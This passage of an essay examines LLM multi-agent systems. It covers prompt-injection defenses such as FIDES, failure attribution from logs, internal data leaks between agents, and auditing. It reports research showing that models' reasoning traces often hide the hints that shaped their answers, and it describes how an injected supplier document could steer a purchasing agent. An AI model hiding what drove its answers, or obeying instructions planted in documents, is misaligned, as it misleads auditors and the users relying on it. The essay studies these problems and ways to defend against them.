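| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

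With FIDES, average completion across the four settings fell from 84% to 50%. Adding the checks to a plain agent would have lowered it to 42%. Some of the loss came from GPT-4o's trouble with variables, and a better model recovers part of it. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

A better model cannot recover the rest so easily, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, such as paying a bill. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the check blocks the payment. This is correct behavior, since the boundary exists to stop the agent from taking instructions from a document, even when the user wants it to.

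Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that this comparison exaggerates the drawbacks of protection. A company would rarely let an unprotected agent spend money without a person approving each payment, yet the figures for the plain agent ignore those approvals. If only tasks that needed no approval are counted, the boundary lets an agent do more on its own. With OpenAI's o3-mini, a plain agent completed 24.3% of tasks on this measure and FIDES completed 50.1%. Their own version, Prudentia, reached 59.1% by giving the main model information about the labels and policies so that it could plan around them.

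Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse a document, which relabels it as trusted. If an email contains ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But if a buyer endorsed the supplier's data sheet after a quick look, the sentence about the seal kit would be trusted as much as the factory's own instructions.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that dividing the work so that only particular agents have sensitive tools can reduce the loss. In the factory, one agent could read suppliers' documents while another, which never sees them, places the orders.

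None of these designs protects an agent from everything. FIDES assumes that the user, the tools and the main model are trustworthy and that the labels are correct. A supplier can still give a false price, because a false price is valid data for the price field. The model can also misunderstand its task without any outside influence, and the agent can then buy the wrong bearing even though every label is correct.

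### Whether such a boundary is still implicit

An agent inside FIDES has a boundary in nearly the programmer's sense of the word. Outsiders can affect its important actions only in ways that a written policy allows, and code enforces that policy. This is good evidence that engineers can protect agents built on language models. It does not support the claim that such agents are encapsulated by default, because none of the protection came from prompting. Costa and colleagues had to label the data, wrap the tools, write the policies and teach the model to work with variables. With the policy check off, the same model was vulnerable to injection again.

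Agent toolkits might one day include such checks as standard. A programmer could then get a protected agent without thinking about it, much as users of older agent toolkits got a ready-made structure. But the protection would come from the toolkit, and it would be incomplete until someone at the factory decided which suppliers' documents to trust and which agent may spend money.

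## Whether hidden state makes multi-agent systems modular

Parnas expected that hiding each module's internals would let teams develop modules separately, change one without changing the others, and understand a program one module at a time. If prompting hides an agent's state, engineers who divide a job among several agents might hope to get the same benefits without designing for them.

### Building agents separately

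A text interface seems to make it easy to develop agents separately. The team building the planning agent only has to know that a diagnosis will arrive in English, whereas the programmers of Parnas's flowchart version had to agree on table formats before they could start.

*Designing LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering Tasks* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews 106 papers on teams of agents that write, test or repair software. In 53 of them, the designers considered modularity, which the review defines as confining modifications to a single component. Correctness was the only quality they considered more often.

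Designers who considered modularity also tended to give each agent a role, such as programmer or tester. They did so in 36 of their 53 papers, compared with 13 of the other 53 papers. In AutoGen, a toolkit for building multi-agent systems, one agent writes code and another runs it. Developers can change how the second agent runs the code, as long as it still accepts the code and returns results that the first agent can interpret.

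These figures describe what designers were aiming for. Cai and colleagues counted a quality if a paper contained explicit evidence that its designers had considered it, so the 53 papers don't show that anyone built the agents separately or changed one without having to change the others. Only five papers considered how easily engineers could diagnose a fault or judge the effects of a change, and only two considered reusing agents in other systems. Reuse would be good evidence that an agent doesn't depend on the other agents in its original system.

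A harder test is to connect agents that keep their state private and see whether they can work together. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,500 runs of such teams in 488 scenarios, from legal work to contract negotiation. The teams used the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor with models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent ran in its own container, with documents and credentials that the others could not see, and the agents could interact only by sending messages.

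The agents could exchange messages from the start, but often didn't. Many contacted nobody unless the task named the documents another agent held. In an antitrust case, the lead agent reported that it had not reviewed an expert's report because nobody had provided it. Another agent had the report, but the lead agent never asked for it. Some agents made the reverse mistake and asked others to analyse files that were on their own machines.

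Adding a new specialist to a growing team often disrupted how agents passed work to each other, even when nobody had rewritten the existing agents. This complicates developing agents independently.

Shekkizhar and colleagues also found no case of an agent checking another agent's factual claim against a source. They conclude that a team is only as reliable as its least reliable member unless the protocol itself checks claims. Ordinary programs also use return values without checking them, but their developers can test each function against a specification of the correct value. The planning agent's developers may have no such specification for a diagnosis.

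The study didn't compare these teams with teams that shared their state, so it can't establish that private state caused the failures. But it shows that private state and a common message format are not enough for independent development. The factory's teams would also have to agree on what each agent knows, when another should ask for it, and who checks the answer. Such agreements can help, since agents contacted each other when the task named what the other held.

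### The same message with a different meaning

Suppose the factory replaces the diagnosis agent's model. The planning agent has instructions to book a repair immediately if a fault is "likely" and to ask for an inspection if it is only "possible". The old model wrote "likely" when the probability was at least 90%, but the new one writes it at 60% or above.

Pump 7 starts vibrating again, and the evidence suggests a 70% chance of a worn bearing. The old model would have described the fault as "possible", and the planning agent would have asked for an inspection. The new model describes it as "likely", so the planning agent books a repair.

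Although neither the message format nor the planning agent has changed, the agent now books some repairs that cost more than they save. If a repair costs €6,000 and leaving a worn bearing in place costs €8,000, a repair is worthwhile only when the probability that the bearing is worn exceeds 6,000/8,000, or 75%.

Parnas's `CHAR(r,w,c)` avoids this problem because its specification fixes which character the function returns. An engineer could replace "likely" with a number in a fixed field, which would also limit what an attacker could put in the message. But the format check would not catch the error if the new model writes 0.9 for faults that are real only 70% of the time.

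Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Loosely-Structured Software*. They write that explicit contracts such as schemas stabilise the syntax of an exchange, while agents coordinate through natural language that they interpret at runtime. To give a probability a fixed meaning, the factory would have to compare the diagnosis agent's estimates with what mechanics find inside the pumps, and repeat the comparison after each change of model.

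Models can fail even to follow the required format. *MASLab* (2025) examines AgentVerse, a system in which a model must first list the agents to recruit. In an unusually bad case, with the model Qwen2.5-14B, format errors accounted for about a fifth of the failures on a set of science questions and 57% on a set of mathematics problems. These errors leave the system without an answer, so somebody will probably notice them, whereas a change in the meaning of "likely" produces a repair order that looks normal.

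The tolerance of language models makes this worse. An agent can usually handle a rephrased message, as Plantbot's action module probably could if the soil module changed its wording. This prevents many small incompatibilities, but it can also let the system keep running after a change that should have stopped it.

### Replacing the model behind a prompt

Engineers can't always avoid such changes by keeping the old model. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) comes from a company with more than a dozen products that use language models, many of which other companies host. Roughly every 12 months, a model is due to be removed from its hosting platform, and the company has to find a replacement for every product that uses it. The company's engineers describe the model and its prompt as coupled. Ideally, they adapt the prompt before judging a new model, because a prompt written for the old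 model may put the new one at a disadvantage.

*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) tests this coupling by shortening prompts until they contain little more than one model needs, then running them on other models. The size of the original model didn't predict how well its prompts would transfer. Prompts shortened for Gemma 2 9B transferred better than those for Qwen2.5-72B, and those for Qwen2.5-32B transferred worst. An engineer who trims the diagnosis agent's prompt to save money may therefore tie it more closely to its current model.

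*Speak for Me* (2026) replaces the model inside an agent that takes part in meetings, while keeping the briefings and the 161 test episodes the same. On a strict measure of recall, the agent scored 28.0% with GPT-4o and 38.3% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The size of the difference is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap slightly and each model helped to judge the results. The balance between speaking up and holding back also shifted with the model, and other agents in a team could easily depend on such a balance.

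The effect of a new model can also depend on the system around it. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, ran two programming teams, ChatDev and MetaGPT, with each of two open-weight models. The table gives the number of runs, out of 100, in which a given failure occurred:

| Failure | ChatDev, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | ChatDev, CodeLlama 7B | MetaGPT, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | MetaGPT, CodeLlama 7B |
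|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating finished steps | 96 | 97 | 35 | 99 |
| Straying from the task | 9 | 76 | 0 | 57 |
| Acting against its own reasoning | 20 | 93 | 16 | 18 |
| Stopping too early | 1 | 25 | 47 | 26 |

CodeLlama is much weaker, so it is unsurprising that most types of failure became more common. But the same replacement made premature stopping more common in ChatDev and less common in MetaGPT. It also greatly increased the mismatch between reasoning and action in one system while hardly changing it in the other. Testing the new model alone would not have revealed these differences.

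How much a change to a team helps can also depend on the model. Cemri and colleagues split a mathematics team into a problem solver, a coder and a verifier. Accuracy rose from 84.3% to 88.8% with GPT-4o, but only from 84.8% to 85.5% with GPT-4, a difference that could easily have been chance. A clearer prompt raised accuracy by about five points with both models.

A text interface lets an engineer connect a new model without editing the other agents, which is a real advantage. The engineer still needs to test those agents with the new model, including for properties that never appear in an interface description, such as resistance to stray instructions.

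### Understanding a team one agent at a time

A team of agents can still fail after an engineer has studied each agent alone and found nothing wrong, so people can't always understand the team one module at a time. In one failure that Cemri and colleagues recorded, a supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in to an account with an email address and a password. The phone agent looked up the instructions, which gave the account's phone number as the username. It tried the email address anyway, then reported only that the credentials were incorrect. The supervisor didn't ask why, and the task failed after repeated failed logins.

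The supervisor's instructions were reasonable given its context, but it lacked a fact that was in the phone agent's context. That fact was hidden in the sense that Henkel and colleagues describe. An engineer has to read both contexts together to understand the failure.

Cemri and colleagues collected 1,642 records of runs from seven multi-agent systems to find out how common different failures are. The systems did programming, mathematics and general tasks. Six experts first studied about 150 records, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and identified 14 kinds of failure. Three people then labelled a sample independently until they agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). OpenAI's o1 model labelled most of the collection, with a kappa of 0.77 against the human labels.

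| Category | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against its own reasoning (13.2%), straying from the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | Incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

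Withholding information, the label for the phone agent's mistake, accounts for only 0.85% of failures. Lost conversation history, restarted conversations, ignored messages and failures to ask for clarification can also leave an agent without information that the system once had. A more generous count that includes them comes to about 15%. This figure is rough, because Cemri and colleagues warn that similar symptoms can have different causes. Still, it suggests that hidden state was not the main problem in these systems, and that sharing everything would not have prevented most of the failures.

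The arrangement of the agents mattered a good deal. ChatDev imitates a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive, programmer and reviewer. The original version completed 25.0% of a set of programming tasks. That rate rose to 34.4% with clearer roles, including a rule that only a superior could end a discussion, and to 40.6% when the agents repeated the work until the chief technology officer's agent approved it. The model stayed the same, so an engineer could not have learned the system's success rate by studying the model.

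An engineer may be able to understand the arrangement without looking inside the agents. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares several ways of connecting agents that estimate probabilities. In one case, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones committed to a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. In another, the agents criticised each other's work and abandoned a correct minority view. The paper concludes from these cases that engineers could probably use a team's configuration alone to predict which failure it is prone to. That understanding would be useful, but it comes from looking at the whole team.

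### Where dividing the work helps

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared teams under more controlled conditions in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, giving a single agent and four team structures the same prompts, tools and computing budget. In the first structure, the agents worked independently and a program joined their results without comparing them. In the second, an orchestrator directed the agents. In the third, the agents talked to each other without an orchestrator, and in the fourth they did so with one.

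The table gives the single agent's average score and the relative change for two of the team structures:

| Task | Single agent (%) | Independent agents | With an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | +57% | +80.8% |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | −11% | −1.2% |
| Web research | 31.8 | −35% | +0.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| Repairing software | 52.2 | −14.9% | −3.1% |
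| Command-line work | 34.4 | +1.7% | −19.2% |

Across all tasks and team structures, the average change was −0.3%. Independent agents were the most strictly separated, and they did worse than the orchestrated team on five of the six tasks. Hidden state can't explain all of that gap, because the independent agents also had nothing to compare or correct their work. But isolating agents clearly didn't improve the results by itself.

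Records of individual runs suggest that the tasks differ so much because some are easier to divide among agents than others. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory they could all already see, and a third to do the crafting. Most of their messages only reconnected steps that didn't need to be separated. In financial analysis, by contrast, different agents could study regulatory news, company filings and the effects on operations, and an orchestrator could combine their findings.

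The Minecraft team resembles the flowchart design that Parnas criticised, in which each major step became a module. Each agent needed the results of the previous step, so dividing the work hid little information and added communication. The financial team is closer to the alternative Parnas proposed, because the other agents didn't need to know how one agent had searched the filings. Assigning agents the job titles of a software company may repeat the flowchart mistake, since analysts, programmers and testers also work in sequence on the same material.

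Kim, Gu and colleagues found that extra agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. Their formula for predicting scores explained only 37% of the variation in new cases, but it identified the best structure for 87% of them. If the 45% rule holds, teams will be worthwhile for fewer tasks as models improve.

A developer who replaces a model may be able to keep the same choice between a team and a single agent for a given task, even if the size of the benefit changes. At financial analysis, an orchestrated team beat a single agent by 70% with OpenAI's models, 128% with Anthropic's and 164% with Google's. At planning, teams did worse than a single agent with all three companies' models.

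### Separate contexts, shared weights

The three agents in the factory may have separate prompts and memories but call the same model. Hiding one agent's context from another does not give them separate weights. If the model learned something false in training about how misaligned shafts vibrate, the diagnosis agent and any agent that checks its work can make the same mistake.

Suppose each of two agents is wrong with probability p, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The probability that both are wrong is

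`P(both wrong) = p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)`

If two agents are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases. This rises to 5.5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 10% if the correlation is 1, in which case the second agent adds no protection.

Using different models doesn't guarantee independence. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair had got wrong, and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer:

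| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A factory that picks the two best models on the market, one for diagnosis and one for checking, may therefore get a less independent check than it expects.

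This affects how well one model can check another. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, that model overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company.

The study compared different models, so it doesn't measure how often two agents with identical weights fail together. Such agents would presumably agree even more often, though different instructions, different documents and randomness in the output can make their answers differ. Giving the checking agent its own evidence is probably more useful than giving it a different personality. If it reads the vibration data itself, it can at least catch errors from a faulty summary or an outdated part number.

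Shared weights also make it harder to change one agent at a time. When a provider withdraws the model, all three agents change on the same day. An engineer then has to test three new agents against each other, instead of testing a new diagnosis agent against a familiar planning agent.

### How much context agents should share

Developers disagree about whether agents should keep their contexts separate. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued in 2025 that agents should share full traces instead of selected messages. It reasoned that actions contain unstated decisions, and that agents that can't see each other's decisions may make incompatible ones. It therefore preferred a single agent with one continuous context.

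In the factory, the purchasing agent might choose an equivalent bearing that takes four hours to fit, and report only that a suitable part will arrive on Wednesday. The planning agent has reserved two hours on Thursday night. Both messages are accurate, but the repair will overrun. If the planning agent had received the purchasing agent's full trace, it could have seen the fitting time.

Anthropic described a system with separate contexts in the same year. A lead agent divides a research question into parts and starts subagents that search in parallel. Each subagent can read a large amount of material and return only its findings, which keeps irrelevant pages out of the lead agent's context. Anthropic acknowledged that this design suits some work poorly, including most programming, where agents depend heavily on each other's decisions.

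The two companies disagreed less than it first appears, because Cognition was writing about programming and Anthropic about research. Kim, Gu and colleagues explain that a single agent has the whole history available at every step, whereas a team loses some of it by compressing it into messages. In exchange, the team can explore several possibilities at once.

Their results fit this explanation fairly well. Every team structure did slightly worse than a single agent at repairing software. At web research, agents that talked directly to each other did 9.2% better, but an orchestrator brought almost no improvement. This result is weaker than Anthropic's design might suggest, possibly because Kim, Gu and colleagues gave teams and single agents equal budgets. Anthropic's agents used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and part of the benefit of a research team may come from using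 more tokens.

Coordination overhead also grows with the team. In tests of app development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose with each agent added beyond that.

Agents can't always share everything. With a closed model, the "full trace" an agent can share consists of messages, tool calls and at most a summary of the reasoning. Agents from different organisations may also hold documents they aren't allowed to disclose, as in Shekkizhar and colleagues' legal scenarios.

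Sharing full traces also makes the system less modular. If the planning agent reads everything the diagnosis agent writes, its behaviour can come to depend on any of it, and replacing the diagnosis model will change much more of that text than the word "likely". For the factory, a sensible compromise would be to share decisions but keep most of the work behind them separate. The diagnosis agent can search ten years of fault logs in its own context. The planning and purchasing agents should both see the chosen part, its delivery date and the time needed to fit it, because a change to any of these can disrupt the other's plans.

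## Whether hidden state can be reconciled with auditing

When agents share only their decisions, an engineer can replace one agent's model with less risk to the others. But someone may later need to find out why a repair went wrong, and the explanation may be in work the other agents never received.

Suppose a mechanic opens pump 7 and the new bearing doesn't fit. The factory had installed a thicker shaft the year before, so the pump now needs a bearing with a 45-millimetre bore, but the new one has a 40-millimetre bore. The diagnosis agent had copied the old part number from an outdated stock record. The purchasing agent had instructions to check every part against the pump's current drawing. It fetched the drawing but still ordered the 40-millimetre bearing.

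### Four questions about one bearing

An audit of this mistake has to answer four questions: what happened, which component caused it, why that component acted as it did, and whether the record is complete. The factory's records help with different ones:

| Record | What happened | Which component | Why | Whether the record is complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | The old part number went from diagnosis to purchasing | Which agent first sent the wrong number | Only the reasons an agent stated | A reply without a request suggests a gap |
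| Tool calls | The purchasing agent fetched the drawing and placed the order | Which agent acted | What information it requested | The supplier's own records should match |
| Stored prompts | What each model received | Whether the agent had the correct size | Which text could have influenced it | They should contain the logged messages and tool results |
| Reasoning traces | Very little | Sometimes the step where the error arose | The model's own account, which may be wrong | The model provider may withhold them |

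The engineer needs the stored prompts to check what information the model received. The tool log shows that the purchasing agent fetched the drawing, but a scaffold that shortens long documents to save tokens might have cut off the line with the bore size. If so, the model never received the correct figure, and the engineer should repair the scaffold. If the line was in the prompt, the model had the figure and didn't act on it. The messages and tool calls would look the same in both cases.

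An auditor can't tell from a log alone whether it is complete, so they have to compare it with records that someone else keeps. For example, the supplier has a copy of the order. The model provider bills for every token, including hidden reasoning, so if the bill covers more tokens than the logged calls used, that suggests some calls are missing from the log.

### Finding the responsible agent in a log

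Reading logs takes a long time, so researchers have tried to get language models to do it. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems into a dataset called Who&When. An algorithm had generated all of the systems except Magentic-One, a team of five agents designed by hand.

For each log, three experts identified the decisive error. If τ is the run, Z(τ) is 1 when the run fails and 0 when it succeeds, and τ[i,t] is the same run with agent i's action at step t corrected, then the decisive error is the earliest pair (i,t) for which

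`Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ[i,t]) = 0`

It is the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have turned failure into success. The experts spent 84 hours on the labels and were initially uncertain about 15% to 30% of them.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways: all at once, one step at a time, and by repeatedly asking which half contained the mistake. Reading the whole log worked best for finding the agent that made the mistake, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Reading step by step worked best for finding the step where it happened, but was right only 14.2% of the time.

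Accuracy has since improved a good deal. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) describe a method called EMFA, which also uses GPT-4o but organises the log first:

1. It finds the step where the failure became visible.
2. It maps which steps used information from which earlier steps.
3. It follows this map backwards, then marks where an error entered, spread or disappeared. It separately looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress.
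4. It selects at most four candidate mistakes and has the model assess whether correcting each would have saved the task.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave the logs directly to newer models. The table shows percentages of correct answers, and the first two GPT-4o rows are from tests without the task's correct solution:

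| Method | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One | Agent, generated systems | Step, generated systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4o, whole log | 53.4 | 3.5 | 51.1 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 32.8 | 8.8 | 26.0 | 15.3 |
| EMFA with GPT-4o | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6 | 39.3 | 61.9 | 46.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.1 | 35.7 | 66.7 | 50.8 |
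| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.9 | 35.7 | 65.1 | 52.4 |

The best 2026 results on this dataset are therefore 82.1% by agent and 52.4% by step, from different models and different kinds of system. The figures for the newer models are rough. They are consistent with test sets of about 28 and 63 logs, so a single Magentic-One log changes the score by 3.6 points.

Models do better on Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark whose creators planted one known error in each run. *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a best step-level score of 72.4%, from Qwen3.8-Max. Planting an error makes its location undisputed, which is often not the case in real failures.

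### Why a full log doesn't settle the cause

Every method in the table had access to the log, but even the best missed the decisive step about half the time. One reason is that the Who&When logs contain what the agents wrote but not everything they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of its failures from such logs.

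TraceElephant is a fuller benchmark, with 220 failures from three systems. Each record includes the agents' inputs and outputs, the raw tool logs and the system's configuration. When the model could search the full record and had the task's correct answer, it found the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs, these figures fell to about 56% and 19%. Keeping prompts clearly helps an investigation, but most answers about the step were wrong even with the full record. On the same benchmark, Su and colleagues report best scores of 70.8% by agent and 38.4% by step, though the two scores again come from different systems.

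People can also agree on every event and still disagree about responsibility. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the diagnosis agent made the decisive error with the bearing, because a correct part number at that point would have prevented the wrong order. Chen and colleagues assign a failure to a later component if its job was to catch the mistake and it didn't. Under their rule, the purchasing agent is responsible because it should have checked the drawing.

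*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this ambiguity with a benchmark that allows several expert perspectives on each failure. This suits an audit of the factory better than naming a single cause, because the engineers should probably both correct the stock record and find out why the check failed.

Even a well-argued attribution remains a hypothesis if nobody has tested it. EMFA prompts a model to imagine the corrected run but doesn't carry it out. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that investigators can't tell from a finished log whether something caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it. They want investigators to restore the system to an earlier point, change only the suspected item, and run the system again.

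To test whether the message led the purchasing agent to order the wrong bearing, an engineer could restore the agent to the moment before the order and replace the old part number in the message with the new one. A single run wouldn't prove much, because a model's output can vary. But if the agent orders the wrong bearing in 18 of 20 runs with the original message and in one of 20 with the corrected message, the original message was very probably a cause.

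This test works only if the restored system matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp checked 24 saved states of a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, using a fixed program in place of a language model. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20%. They differed because the snapshots left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

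The final scores were the same throughout, so comparing outcomes would not have revealed the gap. To check whether a record is complete, an auditor therefore has to compare a replay with the original run step by step. Exact replay may be impossible with a hosted model, in which case the auditor has to compare many runs statistically.

Hiding the agents' state from each other can help an investigation. In *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026), the agents that did a task each review the failure and vote privately on which component was at fault. This method outperformed a single evaluating model in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 50 percentage points. When the agents read each other's reviews before voting, they tended to settle on the same component, often the wrong one.

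### What an audit of outputs misses

An auditor could check only what a system delivers, without reading its internal records. This would catch the wrong bearing, because the bearing itself is delivered, but it would miss any problem that doesn't show up in the output.

El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, measured how often this happens with private data. They wrote 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario has a store of sensitive details and a list of those the task requires. A coordinating agent and a worker agent carried out the tasks using five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which produced 4,979 usable records. A leak meant that a detail the task didn't require had turned up in a given channel:

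| Channel | Records with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final output | 27.2% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Messages between the agents | 68.8% |
| Any of these | 68.9% |

In 2,076 records, or 41.7%, the final output was clean but the system leaked internally. The paper's abstract describes this figure as the share of violations that an output audit misses, but it is a share of all records. Since 68.9% of records had a leak of any kind, an output audit would miss about 60% of the records with leaks (41.7 divided by 68.9).

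In one healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent sent another agent the patient's entire medical record, then returned a harmless appointment confirmation. Filtering the output doesn't prevent internal leaks like this one. In tests without an attacker, one filter reduced the rate of leaks in the output from 48% to 1% but left the rate of internal leaks at 31%.

These figures depend on a strict definition. A message between two agents in the same company counts as a leak even if no outsider reads it, and some of these messages would do no harm. The models are also old, and their leak rates varied widely. Messages between the agents contained a leak in 28.1% of the records for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2% of those for Mistral Large. But all five models leaked more in messages than in outputs, so an audit of outputs alone would miss leaks from every one of them.

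The study also supports hiding state from peers, because agents that receive only what they need have less to leak.

### Whether a trace explains the answer

Stored prompts show what the purchasing agent received. To find out why it ignored the drawing, an auditor would read its reasoning trace, which might contain a sentence such as "The part number matches the stock record, so the size is correct." That sentence explains the agent's choice only if it contributed to the order.

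*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes faithful from unfaithful reasoning by how information gets from a prompt P to an answer A. Reasoning is faithful if the information passes through the reasoning trace C (`P → C → A`) and unfaithful if it affects the answer directly (`P → A`), in which case the trace may be plausible without contributing to the answer.

Researchers usually test this by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a clue that points to a different answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical clue, the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" followed by a letter the model hadn't chosen. If the model switches to that letter, the hint very probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions the hint:

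`faithfulness = switches with the hint mentioned / all switches to the hinted answer`

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic. They used six kinds of hint, from a user's suggestion to an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of traces on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The rate was below 20% in many settings, the figure that *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) quotes. Traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

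*Lie to Me* (2026) tested newer reasoning models from several families with planted hints. Claude Sonnet judged 69.7% of the traces faithful, while a combination of keyword patterns and a locally run model judged 82.6% faithful. The gap between the two methods was largest, at 43 percentage points, for hints that appeal to the user's opinion. The higher rates don't prove that traces have become more faithful since 2025, because the models and the scoring differ.

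The same experiment compared traces with final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, 93.0% of traces and none of the answers mentioned the hint. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, 97.8% of traces and 5.3% of answers did. These counts rely on keywords and are approximate, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. An auditor who received only the answers would have missed nearly all the evidence in the traces.

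Hint experiments also have a weakness, because a trace can omit the hint and still contain the reasoning that determined the answer. For example, a hint that a professor favors option C might lead a model to consider C more carefully, and the model might then choose C because of the arguments in its trace.

The opposite problem also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites models that answer yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?", and justify each answer. It also reports traces that omit important parts of a decision.

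*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises research that found traces tend to be more reliable when a model cannot solve the problem without them. A long calculation of vibration frequencies is therefore probably better evidence than a one-line reason for choosing a supplier. Auditors should treat a trace as a lead to test. If the purchasing agent's trace cites the stock record, auditors can remove that record from the prompt and see whether the order changes.

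In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suppress the internal concepts that a model uses both in its trace and when it answers directly. They conclude that the text alone can't reliably establish faithfulness. Their test requires access to the model's activations.

### How much an outside auditor needs to see

The argument for giving outsiders that kind of access predates most of these agents. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued that auditors who can only query a system and read its outputs can miss failures that their queries don't trigger, and have little evidence to explain the ones they find.

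The paper recommended two further kinds of access. White-box access to the weights and activations lets auditors search for failures more efficiently, interpret the model and retrain it. What the paper calls outside-the-box access covers code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

When Zheng and colleagues asked Qwen 7B to find the failing step in logs from generated systems, its best score was 14.3%. A simple classifier that read the same model's activations scored 47.6%. The classifier had the advantage of training on labelled failures, but the activations evidently contained useful information that the model's answers did not.

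In the case of the wrong bearing, query access is even less useful than Casper and colleagues suggest. An inspector who asks the purchasing agent today why it chose that part starts a new call, with a new prompt and perhaps a corrected stock record. The agent can give a sensible answer that is unrelated to what caused Tuesday's order. The inspector needs the original prompts and tool results, and needs the weights only if these don't show the cause.

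Companies have serious reasons to refuse wide access. Anyone who copies a model's weights can use them without paying, and reasoning traces help competitors imitate a model. Suppliers who saw the factory's records would learn that it pays up to 15% above list price for urgent parts.

A complete log also creates a privacy problem because it collects every sensitive detail the agents exchanged, including details they should never have exchanged. AgentLeak treats logs as another channel through which data can escape, and El Yagoubi and colleagues cite the EU's data protection law to support limiting internal sharing to what is necessary. Keeping an archive of prompts weakens security too, because it attracts attackers and every additional reader gives them another way in.

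These are good reasons to control access, but they don't justify refusing it altogether. Casper and colleagues themselves proposed safeguards such as supervised work on the developer's premises, restricted interfaces and legal duties of confidentiality. A safety inspector could read the prompts behind one order without taking a copy of the factory's archive.

### The logs that EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) already requires logging and traceability for high-risk systems. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues note that *POIROT* is partly a response to the Act's demands on these systems.

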